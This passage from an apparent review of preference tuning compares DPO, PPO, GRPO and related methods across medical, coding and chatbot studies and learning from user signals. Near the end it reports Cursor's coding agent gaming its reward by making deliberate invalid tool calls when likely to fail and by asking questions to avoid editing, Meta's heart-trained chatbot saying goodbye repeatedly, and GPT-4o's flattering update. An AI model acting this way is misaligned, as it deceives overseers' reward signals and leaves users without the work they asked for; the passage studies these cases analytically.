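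Ethayarajh and colleagues, who invented KTO, tested it by splitting each pair in their data into one good and one bad example. They report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Another of their results makes the exact loss look less important. They trained models with a simplified, offline version of PPO that gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, instead of using learned scores. This did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings.

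Reference-free methods avoid running a reference model alongside the policy. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so long answers don't score lower merely because they contain more tokens, and it trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a set margin. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers with a penalty when the rejected ones are too likely, in a single stage of training. Neither method explicitly penalizes drift, so a developer has to control it in some other way, such as by using small training steps.

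### Old answers and fresh ones

Basic DPO learns from a fixed file of comparisons, so, as with offline collection, raters never see the policy's newer mistakes. If another model wrote the answers in the file, they can also differ from the policy's own from the start. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model for a dialogue dataset, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers so that the reference model would better resemble the source of the data.

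PPO always trains on the policy's current answers. This helps only if the reward model, which was trained on older answers, can score the new ones accurately. Citing earlier work, *BiasGRPO* (2026) reports that PPO often generalises better because the policy explores by generating its own answers, while DPO is more stable and less prone to exploiting errors in a reward model.

A team can get some of both by running DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates new pairs of answers, raters or a reward model choose the better answer in each pair, and DPO trains the policy on those choices. This is close to the batched schedule that the second summarisation project used with PPO. Running DPO in rounds brings back much of the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid, and if people make the choices, they have to keep comparing answers throughout training.

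### Does reinforcement learning give better results?

The original test favoured DPO over PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model of about 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged the DPO summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared summaries from the two methods chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

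The PPO models may have been weak baselines. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used a ready-made PPO model and could find no setting in which it outperformed an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. A later study cited by Zeng and colleagues found the opposite result on the same collection of dialogues. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning appears to be necessary to get the best performance from a model. One comparison with an AI judge is weak evidence for that, although the theoretical concern about answers missing from the data supports the same conclusion.

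More recent results don't settle it. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write plans for an agent. With DPO the agent followed 21% of its instructions successfully and with GRPO 18%, a difference of nine instructions. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applied six methods to the same small models and scored them on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role play. These are the averages for two of the models:

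| Method | SmolLM-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.84 | 6.33 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 |

PPO came first on SmolLM and second to last on Llama, while SimPO came last on SmolLM and first on Llama. Apart from ORPO's collapse on Llama, no method moved a model's average by more than 0.3, and several lowered it slightly. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. SmolLM's coding score fell from 4.75 to between 3.70 and 4.10 under every method except SimPO, while Llama's coding score rose under every method except ORPO.

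Ethayarajh and colleagues found in their tests that model size mattered more than the choice between the better losses. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference tuning added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning, and differences between methods became statistically significant only at 13 billion. They argue that no loss is best in every setting. For a team adapting a model to one task, DPO is probably the sensible first choice, because it takes little compute and the evidence that more compute-intensive methods work better is mixed. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when the team has a score it trusts on new answers, or when its comparisons cover only a small part of what the model might write.

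### New knowledge or a new order

The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so no reward can produce an answer that the reference model would never give. This suggests preference tuning only changes how likely a model is to give each answer it could already give.

The judgments also contain little information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the roughly 65,000 judgments in the second summarisation project come to at most about 8 kilobytes, the size of a few pages of plain text. That is enough to convey what people want in a summary, but it can convey very few facts.

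Reordering can still look like a new ability. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time without having learned any new steps. Zeng and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can lead a model to better answers than those in its SFT data. That is compatible with reordering, because the model could have written those answers before, if only rarely. Developers can also put outside material into the comparisons. If an expert writes the preferred answers, DPO might teach the model some of their content, as supervised fine-tuning would.

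In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested DPO on a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. They trained it on general text, then on medical text, then with supervised fine-tuning on exam-style questions, and finally with DPO. They made the preference pairs from answer keys instead of human ratings, treating the right option as preferred and each wrong option as rejected. Unusually for preference data, there is therefore no doubt about which answer is better.

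DPO increased the average margin between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers about fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.54, but average accuracy on four sets of questions rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%. On questions from American medical licensing exams, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 28.1%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The average gain is a little uncertain because, for one set, the paper reports a rise from 29.7% to 32.4% in its table but a slight fall in its text. Without that rise, the average after DPO would be 37.7%.

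A margin can grow this much without changing accuracy because accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. If a model gets one question right by a margin of 0.6 and another wrong by 0.4, its average margin is 0.1. If training widens the first margin to 1.5 and doesn't change the second, the average rises to 0.55, but the model still gets one of the two questions right. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not supply missing knowledge.

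Their results fit that reading, but they are weak evidence that preference tuning in general can't add knowledge, because training on medical text didn't add much either. After more than a billion tokens of that text, the model was much better at predicting medical language, but its average accuracy on three of the question sets had only gone from 29.9% to 30.0%. A model this small may have no room for more facts, whatever the training method. A better test would use a model large enough to learn from the medical text, then give it the same facts through comparisons.

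The wider margin may also be more useful than the accuracy figures suggest. Rahman and colleagues counted only the model's top choice, but chatbots often pick answers at random according to their probabilities. With only two possible answers, a model would give the right one 53% of the time at a margin of 0.10 and 63% of the time at a margin of 0.54.

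## What preference tuning has achieved in medicine, coding and other domains

MedLLM's preference pairs came from exam answer keys, so no doctor compared two of its answers. Several other projects that adapt a model to a profession also train on pairs of a better and a worse answer, drawn from old records, other language models or general-purpose datasets. These projects can show whether training on pairs improves a specialised model, but they are weaker evidence about what a model would learn from specialists' own choices.

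### How a specialised project is built

A specialised project usually follows the same steps as the customer-service example, but the team often trains the model on text from the field, such as medical literature or repair manuals, before SFT. Specialists then replace ordinary raters. For example, *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* describes how practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine rank the model's answers. Specialists should also do the blind comparisons at the end.

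Specialists' time is expensive, so some teams make the pairs without it. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, set out to train a medical chatbot that would not leak details about the patients in its training data. The preferred answers are replies that real physicians gave to patients. For the rejected ones, Bhujel prompted a general language model to reply as a non-expert and to avoid any detailed discussion of possible diagnoses. A program removes pairs whose two replies are too similar, which leaves between 10,000 and 50,000. (The paper's pseudocode describes a different procedure, in which an AI evaluator picks the better of several sampled answers.)

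These pairs take almost none of doctors' time, but the two replies in each are easy to tell apart. A reward model could get most of them right by favouring detail and medical vocabulary. One optional filter even keeps a pair only if the physician's reply scores clearly higher on a formula that counts medical terms. Choosing between two detailed, plausible answers would be much harder for a doctor, and a medical chatbot needs to learn that judgment.

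*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses doctors' original replies as the rejected answers and versions rewritten to be more soothing as the preferred ones. Both projects may have chosen sensibly, because a doctor's reply can be medically sound and still sound cold. But a model trained with DPO mainly learns the difference between the two answers in each pair, so if the rewriting also dropped a warning or softened a diagnosis, the model would learn to do that too.

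### Infertility care at one hospital

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of adapting a model to plan infertility treatment. The researchers used 8,201 patient records from West China Second University Hospital, and asked doctors to judge two of the results. The model reads nine items about each patient, including her age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and medical history. It writes out its reasoning and then gives five answers: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis in free text, one of 11 assisted-reproduction procedures, one of 12 drug regimens for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose.

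The researchers started with a medical version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and trained it with SFT on 80% of the records. The records contained the five answers but not the reasoning. Writing thousands of explanations by hand would have taken too long, so a language model wrote them, following six worked examples that two senior doctors had prepared.

The other three methods built on this SFT model. The simplest added treatment guidelines to the prompt. For DPO, the preferred answer came from the patient's record, and the rejected answer was the SFT model's own answer for the same patient. No doctor compared the two. The researchers assembled 1,678 cases, many of them rare or ones that the SFT model often got wrong. They also included 300 for which the SFT model had already chosen the recorded procedure and regimen, so DPO was partly training the model away from correct answers.

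The fourth method, GRPO, used a program that scored the model's answers against the record. The program gave 0.3 for the right procedure, 0.3 for the right drug regimen and 0.2 for the right type of infertility. A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned 0.2, and a dose within 50 units earned 0.1. A plan with the right type and procedure, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. Neither the initial diagnosis nor the reasoning affected the reward.

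The table gives the automatic scores. All figures are percentages except the dose error, and an AI judge decided whether the free-text diagnoses matched.

| Measure | SFT | SFT with guidelines | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Procedure | 73.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Drug regimen | 63.7 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Average of the three above | 76.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
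| Initial diagnosis, at least partly right | 87.5 | 87.2 | 41.3 | 89.4 |
| Initial diagnosis, fully right | 16.1 | 16.1 | 4.6 | 20.3 |
| Average dose error, in units | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the best average, but its lead over SFT was small. On the choice of procedure, the lead amounted to about 22 of the roughly 820 test patients, and SFT did better on drug regimens and doses. Some of the gains for rare procedures rest on very few cases. GRPO's score for one kind of embryo testing rose by 20.9 points because the model recognised about ten of 16 patients instead of seven. Its score fell by 5.9 points for the standard form of sperm injection, a much more common procedure. Liu and colleagues ran no significance tests on the automatic scores. They also gathered cases for DPO and GRPO by running the SFT model on both the training and the test records. They don't say clearly whether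 some test patients ended up in the later training data, which would inflate the scores of both methods.

DPO's average was close to SFT's, but its initial diagnoses collapsed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two long answers in each pair shared so much text that it diluted the signal about the diagnosis, leading the model to give oversimplified answers. This would fit DPO's known weakness on pairs with a lot of shared wording. However, the researchers describe only one DPO setting, so the collapse may have come from that setting or from how they built the pairs.

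### What the doctors preferred

Specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases. For each, they saw the SFT model's answer, the GRPO model's answer and the original physician's plan, without knowing which was which. They chose the SFT answer as the best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO answer 26.2% and the original plan 22.7%.

They also scored the two models' answers out of five. SFT got 4.17 for reasoning against 4.08 for GRPO, and 4.21 for treatment feasibility against 4.09. These differences were barely statistically significant after correcting for testing several measures, and diagnostic accuracy scores did not differ significantly. A gap of about a tenth of a point is compatible with a two-to-one preference for SFT if many of those preferences were slight. The SFT answers contained irrelevant or invented information slightly more often, at 18.6% against 15.0%.

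Liu and colleagues call this result an alignment paradox because doctors preferred the model with the lower automatic scores. They attribute it to a reward that counted final answers and ignored explanations. That is plausible, but the original plans suggest a broader problem with the automatic scores. Those plans were the answer key, so they would have scored 100% on the automatic measure, yet doctors chose them least often. If the original plans came with less explanation than the models' answers, that alone could account for their poor showing. It would also mean that the doctors were partly judging how well each answer was explained. Nobody checked which plan would have been more likely to lead to a pregnancy, so the result does not show that the models plan treatment better than physicians do.

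The study also cannot show how doctors would have judged DPO, because they never saw its answers. It covers only one hospital, with its own treatment practices, and one fairly small model. The most important limit here is that neither DPO nor GRPO learned from doctors' preferences, which were used only in the final test. Researchers still need to train the model on those choices and see whether a new panel of doctors likes the result.

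### Clinical tasks on which DPO helped

A comparison from the United States was more favourable to DPO. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), with SFT. They then trained the best SFT version of each model further with DPO on the same examples. Each cell gives the figures for the starting model, after SFT and after DPO, in that order.

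| Task and measure | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer medical exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarise hospital discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.58, 0.66 |
| Decide whether the message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

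F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. For Mistral after SFT, the paper's abstract gives an F1 of 0.52 instead of 0.58 for deciding who should answer a message. All the gains from DPO in the table are statistically significant, and none of the small losses are.

The exam result is the most solid. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the models had to write an answer, and at least two doctors graded each one, agreeing on 97.2% of questions. The preference pairs came from an answer key, as MedLLM's did, but these models gained 7 or 8 points, while MedLLM gained very little. They have 70 to 80 times as many parameters and probably contained far more medical knowledge for training to draw out. The gains are also larger than the experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues would suggest, since preference tuning there added almost nothing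 to SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The summary results are much weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, an older Llama model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 also scored the results, so the models may simply have learned to write more like GPT-4. Neither the training nor the scoring used doctors' views of what makes a good summary.

One physician sorted real patient messages from Stanford clinics. The label he chose was used as the preferred answer and the other label as the rejected one. This was expert judgment, though he was classifying messages rather than comparing answers.

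Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while the contrast between good and bad answers lets models learn subtler patterns through DPO, but their experiment doesn't establish this. If a message can go only to a physician or to a medical assistant, the right label already determines the wrong one, so the rejected answer adds no information. The improvement must come from how DPO uses the labels or from the extra round of training. A second round of SFT on the same examples, with settings tuned as carefully, would have helped separate these two explanations.

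DPO took two to four times as much compute as SFT, but the total was still small. A thousand training steps on the summaries took 160 minutes with DPO and 50 minutes with SFT on a single GPU.

### What pairs add to good examples

*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a paper on managing online reviews, claims that models with SFT alone consistently perform worse than those with preference tuning. The studies it cites for this are mostly about general assistants. In specialised work, results are more mixed and depend on what the SFT model gets wrong.

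Preference pairs are useful when a model has learned a bad habit from good examples. Radiologists often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, so a model that imitates their reports can learn to mention earlier scans it has never seen, and training on more such reports would reinforce the habit. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes how Banerjee and colleagues used DPO to suppress these invented comparisons, reportedly without making the reports less accurate. GPT-4 curated the pairs, which may be good enough here because recognizing a reference to an earlier scan takes little medical judgment. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, also reports that preference tuning improves radiology reports over SFT alone, mainly by reducing invented findings and improving structure. It adds that preference tuning designed for medical images works better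 than general-purpose DPO.

Comparisons should also help when several answers are acceptable. In the infertility study, no method beat SFT on the drug regimen. Liu and colleagues point out that more than one regimen may suit the same patient, so a reward that accepts only the recorded one penalises reasonable alternatives. A doctor comparing two plans could accept both regimens and choose on other grounds, such as the risk of side effects. Comparisons of summaries can also capture judgements that an answer key can't, such as whether leaving out a medication is worse than getting a date wrong. These are good reasons to expect specialists' comparisons to be worth their cost, although neither the infertility study nor the American one collected any.

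Preference tuning has less to add when a task has a clear rule that SFT can teach. Savage and colleagues defined a urinary tract infection as white blood cells in the urine together with certain symptoms, and both models were nearly perfect after SFT on 300 examples, with no preference pairs. Preference tuning can still help when a task has fixed categories, as it did with the patient messages. Those categories depended on a physician's sense of what was urgent, and SFT had left plenty of room for improvement.

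Preference pairs may not help when the model lacks a skill altogether. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the American study, included a task that the published version leaves out. The models had to distinguish three causes of low blood sodium in 1,200 cases that differed only in three laboratory values. Both models started with an F1 of 0.18, and neither SFT nor DPO improved it significantly. If that F1 is an average over the three diagnoses, a model that gave the same diagnosis every time would score about 0.17.

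Missing facts are a related problem. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked a model to name the most powerful medicine of 2026 and rewarded it for answering "AHA-Medicine", a made-up drug. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model never produced the name and so never earned the reward. The model learned the name with SFT on answers that contained it. The reward was programmed, but human raters would have met the same obstacle.

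Chen and colleagues argue that starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range of answers that reinforcement learning can later explore. Their alternative adds answers from a stronger source during reinforcement learning, which supply what the model could not find for itself, and drops each answer as soon as the model can write a higher-scoring one. On HealthBench, a medical test that uses rubrics written by physicians, this method scored 67.2, compared with 64.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 59.8 for reinforcement learning alone.

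### Car repair, code and customer service

Developers can also tune a specialised model on preference data from outside its field. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues at Hitachi (2025) built DiagnosticSLM, a 3-billion-parameter model that helps technicians diagnose faults in cars. They trained it on 206 million tokens of automotive text and then on about 72,000 questions and answers, of which 20,000 were about cars. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set of preference pairs. They say they plan to build an automotive preference set and repeat this step.

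On 876 multiple-choice questions in the style of American mechanics' certification exams, DiagnosticSLM got 45.3% right, compared with 36.5% for the standard instruction-following version of the same Llama model. After training on automotive text alone, the model had chosen option C for 868 of the questions and scored 23.5%, so the later stages clearly mattered. But the comparison leaves out the model after SFT and before DPO, so it does not show whether the general preference pairs used in DPO helped. DPO took 144 hours of processor time, three times as much as SFT.

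In coding, some of the results that companies have advertised come from training models to imitate examples. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) featured Genie, a programming assistant that the company Cosine had trained on examples of real software engineers at work. Genie solved 43.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which was a record at the time. Tests can show whether a bug is fixed, so engineers' opinions matter more for judging whether code is readable or fits a team's conventions. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, lists code quality and style among the uses of DPO.

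The guide's worked example is about tone. An imaginary company, Good Vibes Corp, wants its customer-service assistant to sound upbeat. One model writes both answers in each of 500 pairs, with instructions to be "outrageously friendly" in the preferred answer and to be terse and show no empathy in the rejected one. OpenAI says this synthetic data is only an illustration, and that developers should collect thousands or tens of thousands of good pairs. The example still shows a problem with promoting preference tuning for tone, because the model that wrote the cheerful answers is the same one the guide then trains. A single line of instructions had already produced the style that DPO was supposed to teach.

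### OpenAI's preference service and its closure

OpenAI had offered DPO since at least June 2025, although Savage and colleagues complained that September that the leading commercial providers did not. Customers uploaded a file in which each line held a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and OpenAI used it to train a private version of one of its models. OpenAI recommended the service for "generating chat messages with the right tone and style" and for summaries that focus on the right things. It advised customers to run SFT on some of the preferred answers first, and warned against using DPO to teach a completely new task or where people have no clear preference. For medical diagnosis, OpenAI suggested a different service, which uses reinforcement learning to raise the grades that experts give to a model's answers. That service requires the experts to agree on the ideal answer.

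OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its timeline, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can use a tuned model for as long as its base model is available, which in most cases will not be long. The documentation lists three models for DPO, all from the GPT-4.1 family. The smallest is due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and the other two are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, about a week after the last day for starting training jobs.

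Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which the company explained that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for managing the instructions given to coding agents and so has an interest in this view. But the explanation makes sense for the uses OpenAI had recommended, such as setting tone and format, because a customer can often describe these in a prompt.

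In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user who creates fictional characters writes that prompts and retrieved documents are not enough to give a character a consistent personality. That is one person's experience, but training on examples and comparisons ought to help in such cases, because a personality is easier to recognise than to describe. In medicine, Chen and colleagues report that their specialised model, with 27 billion parameters, outscored GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench. If independent tests confirm this, there is still a case for specialised training in medicine, even though general models have improved.

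Teams that want to keep tuning models have other options. Anyone with suitable hardware can run DPO on an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, as the medical and automotive projects did. This also keeps patients' records and company documents in-house. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning, Google for its Gemini models and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft also documents its own service. Customers would need to check whether these services accept preference pairs, because managed fine-tuning often supports only SFT.

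Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, told developers to expect a lasting split in which most companies improve their prompts and tools without changing the model. A few, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, with reinforcement learning that runs continuously on their own products.

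## Learning from the people who use a product

Companies that continuously train the models in their products learn mostly from their users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports that the code-completion model in Cursor, a code editor, handles more than 400 million requests a day. By comparison, the second summarisation project collected about 65,000 judgments in total. Users also know what they wanted from an answer, which InstructGPT's raters often had to guess. But users have no instructions and no duty to judge carefully, and most just want to get on with their work.

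### What users' actions measure

Some signals are explicit, meaning the user intends to give an opinion. Others are implicit, and the developer has to infer the user's opinion from what they do next.

| What the user does | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | A strong enough opinion to click | Silence could mean anything |
| Adds a heart or another emoji | Warmth at that moment | People also react to a friendly goodbye |
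| Picks one of two answers | Which answer seemed better | The user may click at random to move on |
| Accepts a suggestion | Whether it looked worth using | It may contain a fault the user missed |
| Edits an answer | What the user wanted changed | The user may have had a new idea |
| Asks for another answer | Dissatisfaction, or a wish for variety | The first answer may have been fine |
| Keeps talking | Interest | A wrong answer also prompts a reply |
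| Comes back next week | The value of the whole product | Nobody can tell which answer mattered |

Few users give explicit feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns very little about what people want from answers on other topics, such as tax.

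Users can also judge only what they were shown, so a thumbs up for a mediocre answer doesn't show that the model could have written a much better one. Users also usually react at once, before they know how things turn out. In the late parcel example, a customer would probably give a thumbs up to reply A, which promises a full refund, and find out days later that the shop won't pay it.

### How the signals become training data

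A choice between two answers is already a comparison, so developers can use it for DPO or to train a reward model. An edit can also supply one. If the shop's service agent rewrites a draft before sending it, the rewrite is the preferred reply and the draft is the rejected one.

A heart or a thumbs up applies to a single answer. KTO can use such labels directly, or the developer can train a reward model to predict whether an answer will get one. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to the rater's choice. The reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two answers a rater would choose than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data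 grew. But the raters had seen both answers, so their labels were probably much less noisy than users' reactions.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from ordinary follow-up messages. In its example, a user who wants only a yes or no asks whether water is wet, and complains when the model answers with a whole sentence. The method recalculates the probability of each token in that answer with the complaint added to the model's input. Training then encourages the tokens that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. The user doesn't have to rate anything, but the method works only if the model understands the complaint.

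### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, and sometimes there isn't enough information for any model to predict the next edit, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

One solution is a separate filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain and colleagues instead trained the suggestion model itself, with rewards based on what users did.

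Suppose a suggestion should appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The developers can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so showing nothing is better. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size. Otherwise, a closing bracket that almost everyone accepts would earn more than ten useful lines that half of users accept.

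The label can be very simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system. The imitation counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The time limit means that a suggestion also counts as rejected when the user is interrupted, for example by a phone call.

Cursor's training method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so the company has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. In September 2025 this took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

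Most of this improvement probably came from showing fewer bad suggestions. Cursor doesn't give the original acceptance rate, but suppose it was 30%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users would have accepted 300 and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 38.4%, or 303, and reject 487. They would accept about as many suggestions as before and see 30% fewer that they didn't want. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

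### When the coding agent learned to avoid blame

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent, which carries out whole tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues turn users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. They report results from an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster, so shorter waits may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

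The agent also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and the developers had been discarding any example with an invalid call. The agent learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, because the failure then didn't count against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and it learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Asking is often right, but the reward never penalized asking too many questions. The agent's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the developers had not noticed and changed the reward. Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing was meant to encourage silence, but here a similar way to avoid a penalty encouraged the agent not to do its job.

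Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users, and that each attempt becomes "a bug report". This is partly right, since users usually complain when their code doesn't work. But both tricks worked because of how Cursor turned users' behaviour into rewards, and the developers caught the second by monitoring how often the agent edited code.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

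Meta's signal was much broader. Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction partly because it was associated with people coming back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people return, because someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give more hearts and come back.

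The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million messages and adding examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, as scored by reward models trained on the judgments of paid raters. The versions differed in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

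| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weak because it only just reached statistical significance, and the test treated every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many of them.

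The tuned models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. But users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so training rewarded goodbyes. When one user said hello, a tuned model replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

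Han and colleagues saw this kind of repetition only at the higher weight and considered the lower one a healthy balance, but most of the increase in "bye" had already happened at 0.1. They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the lower weight and 16% for the higher, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.25 would mean raters preferred the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but a smaller one than 16% suggests.

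The reward model also scored justified refusals too low, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they treated it as useful mainly for tone. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye isn't rewarded unless the conversation is ending.

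The signal looks more promising for testing updates before release. Across ten earlier models not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore use the reward model, alongside other checks, to spot an update that users would like less.

Another Meta team gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting five signals, including whether the user replied within 10 minutes, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two, continued conversation and thumbs up, to help select answers for supervised fine-tuning. The main reward came from comparisons by trained raters.

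Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The other had been optimized too heavily for its learned score. The method achieved the higher engagement that Nie and colleagues wanted, but the results don't show whether the extra time with an artificial character was good for users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of what had happened.

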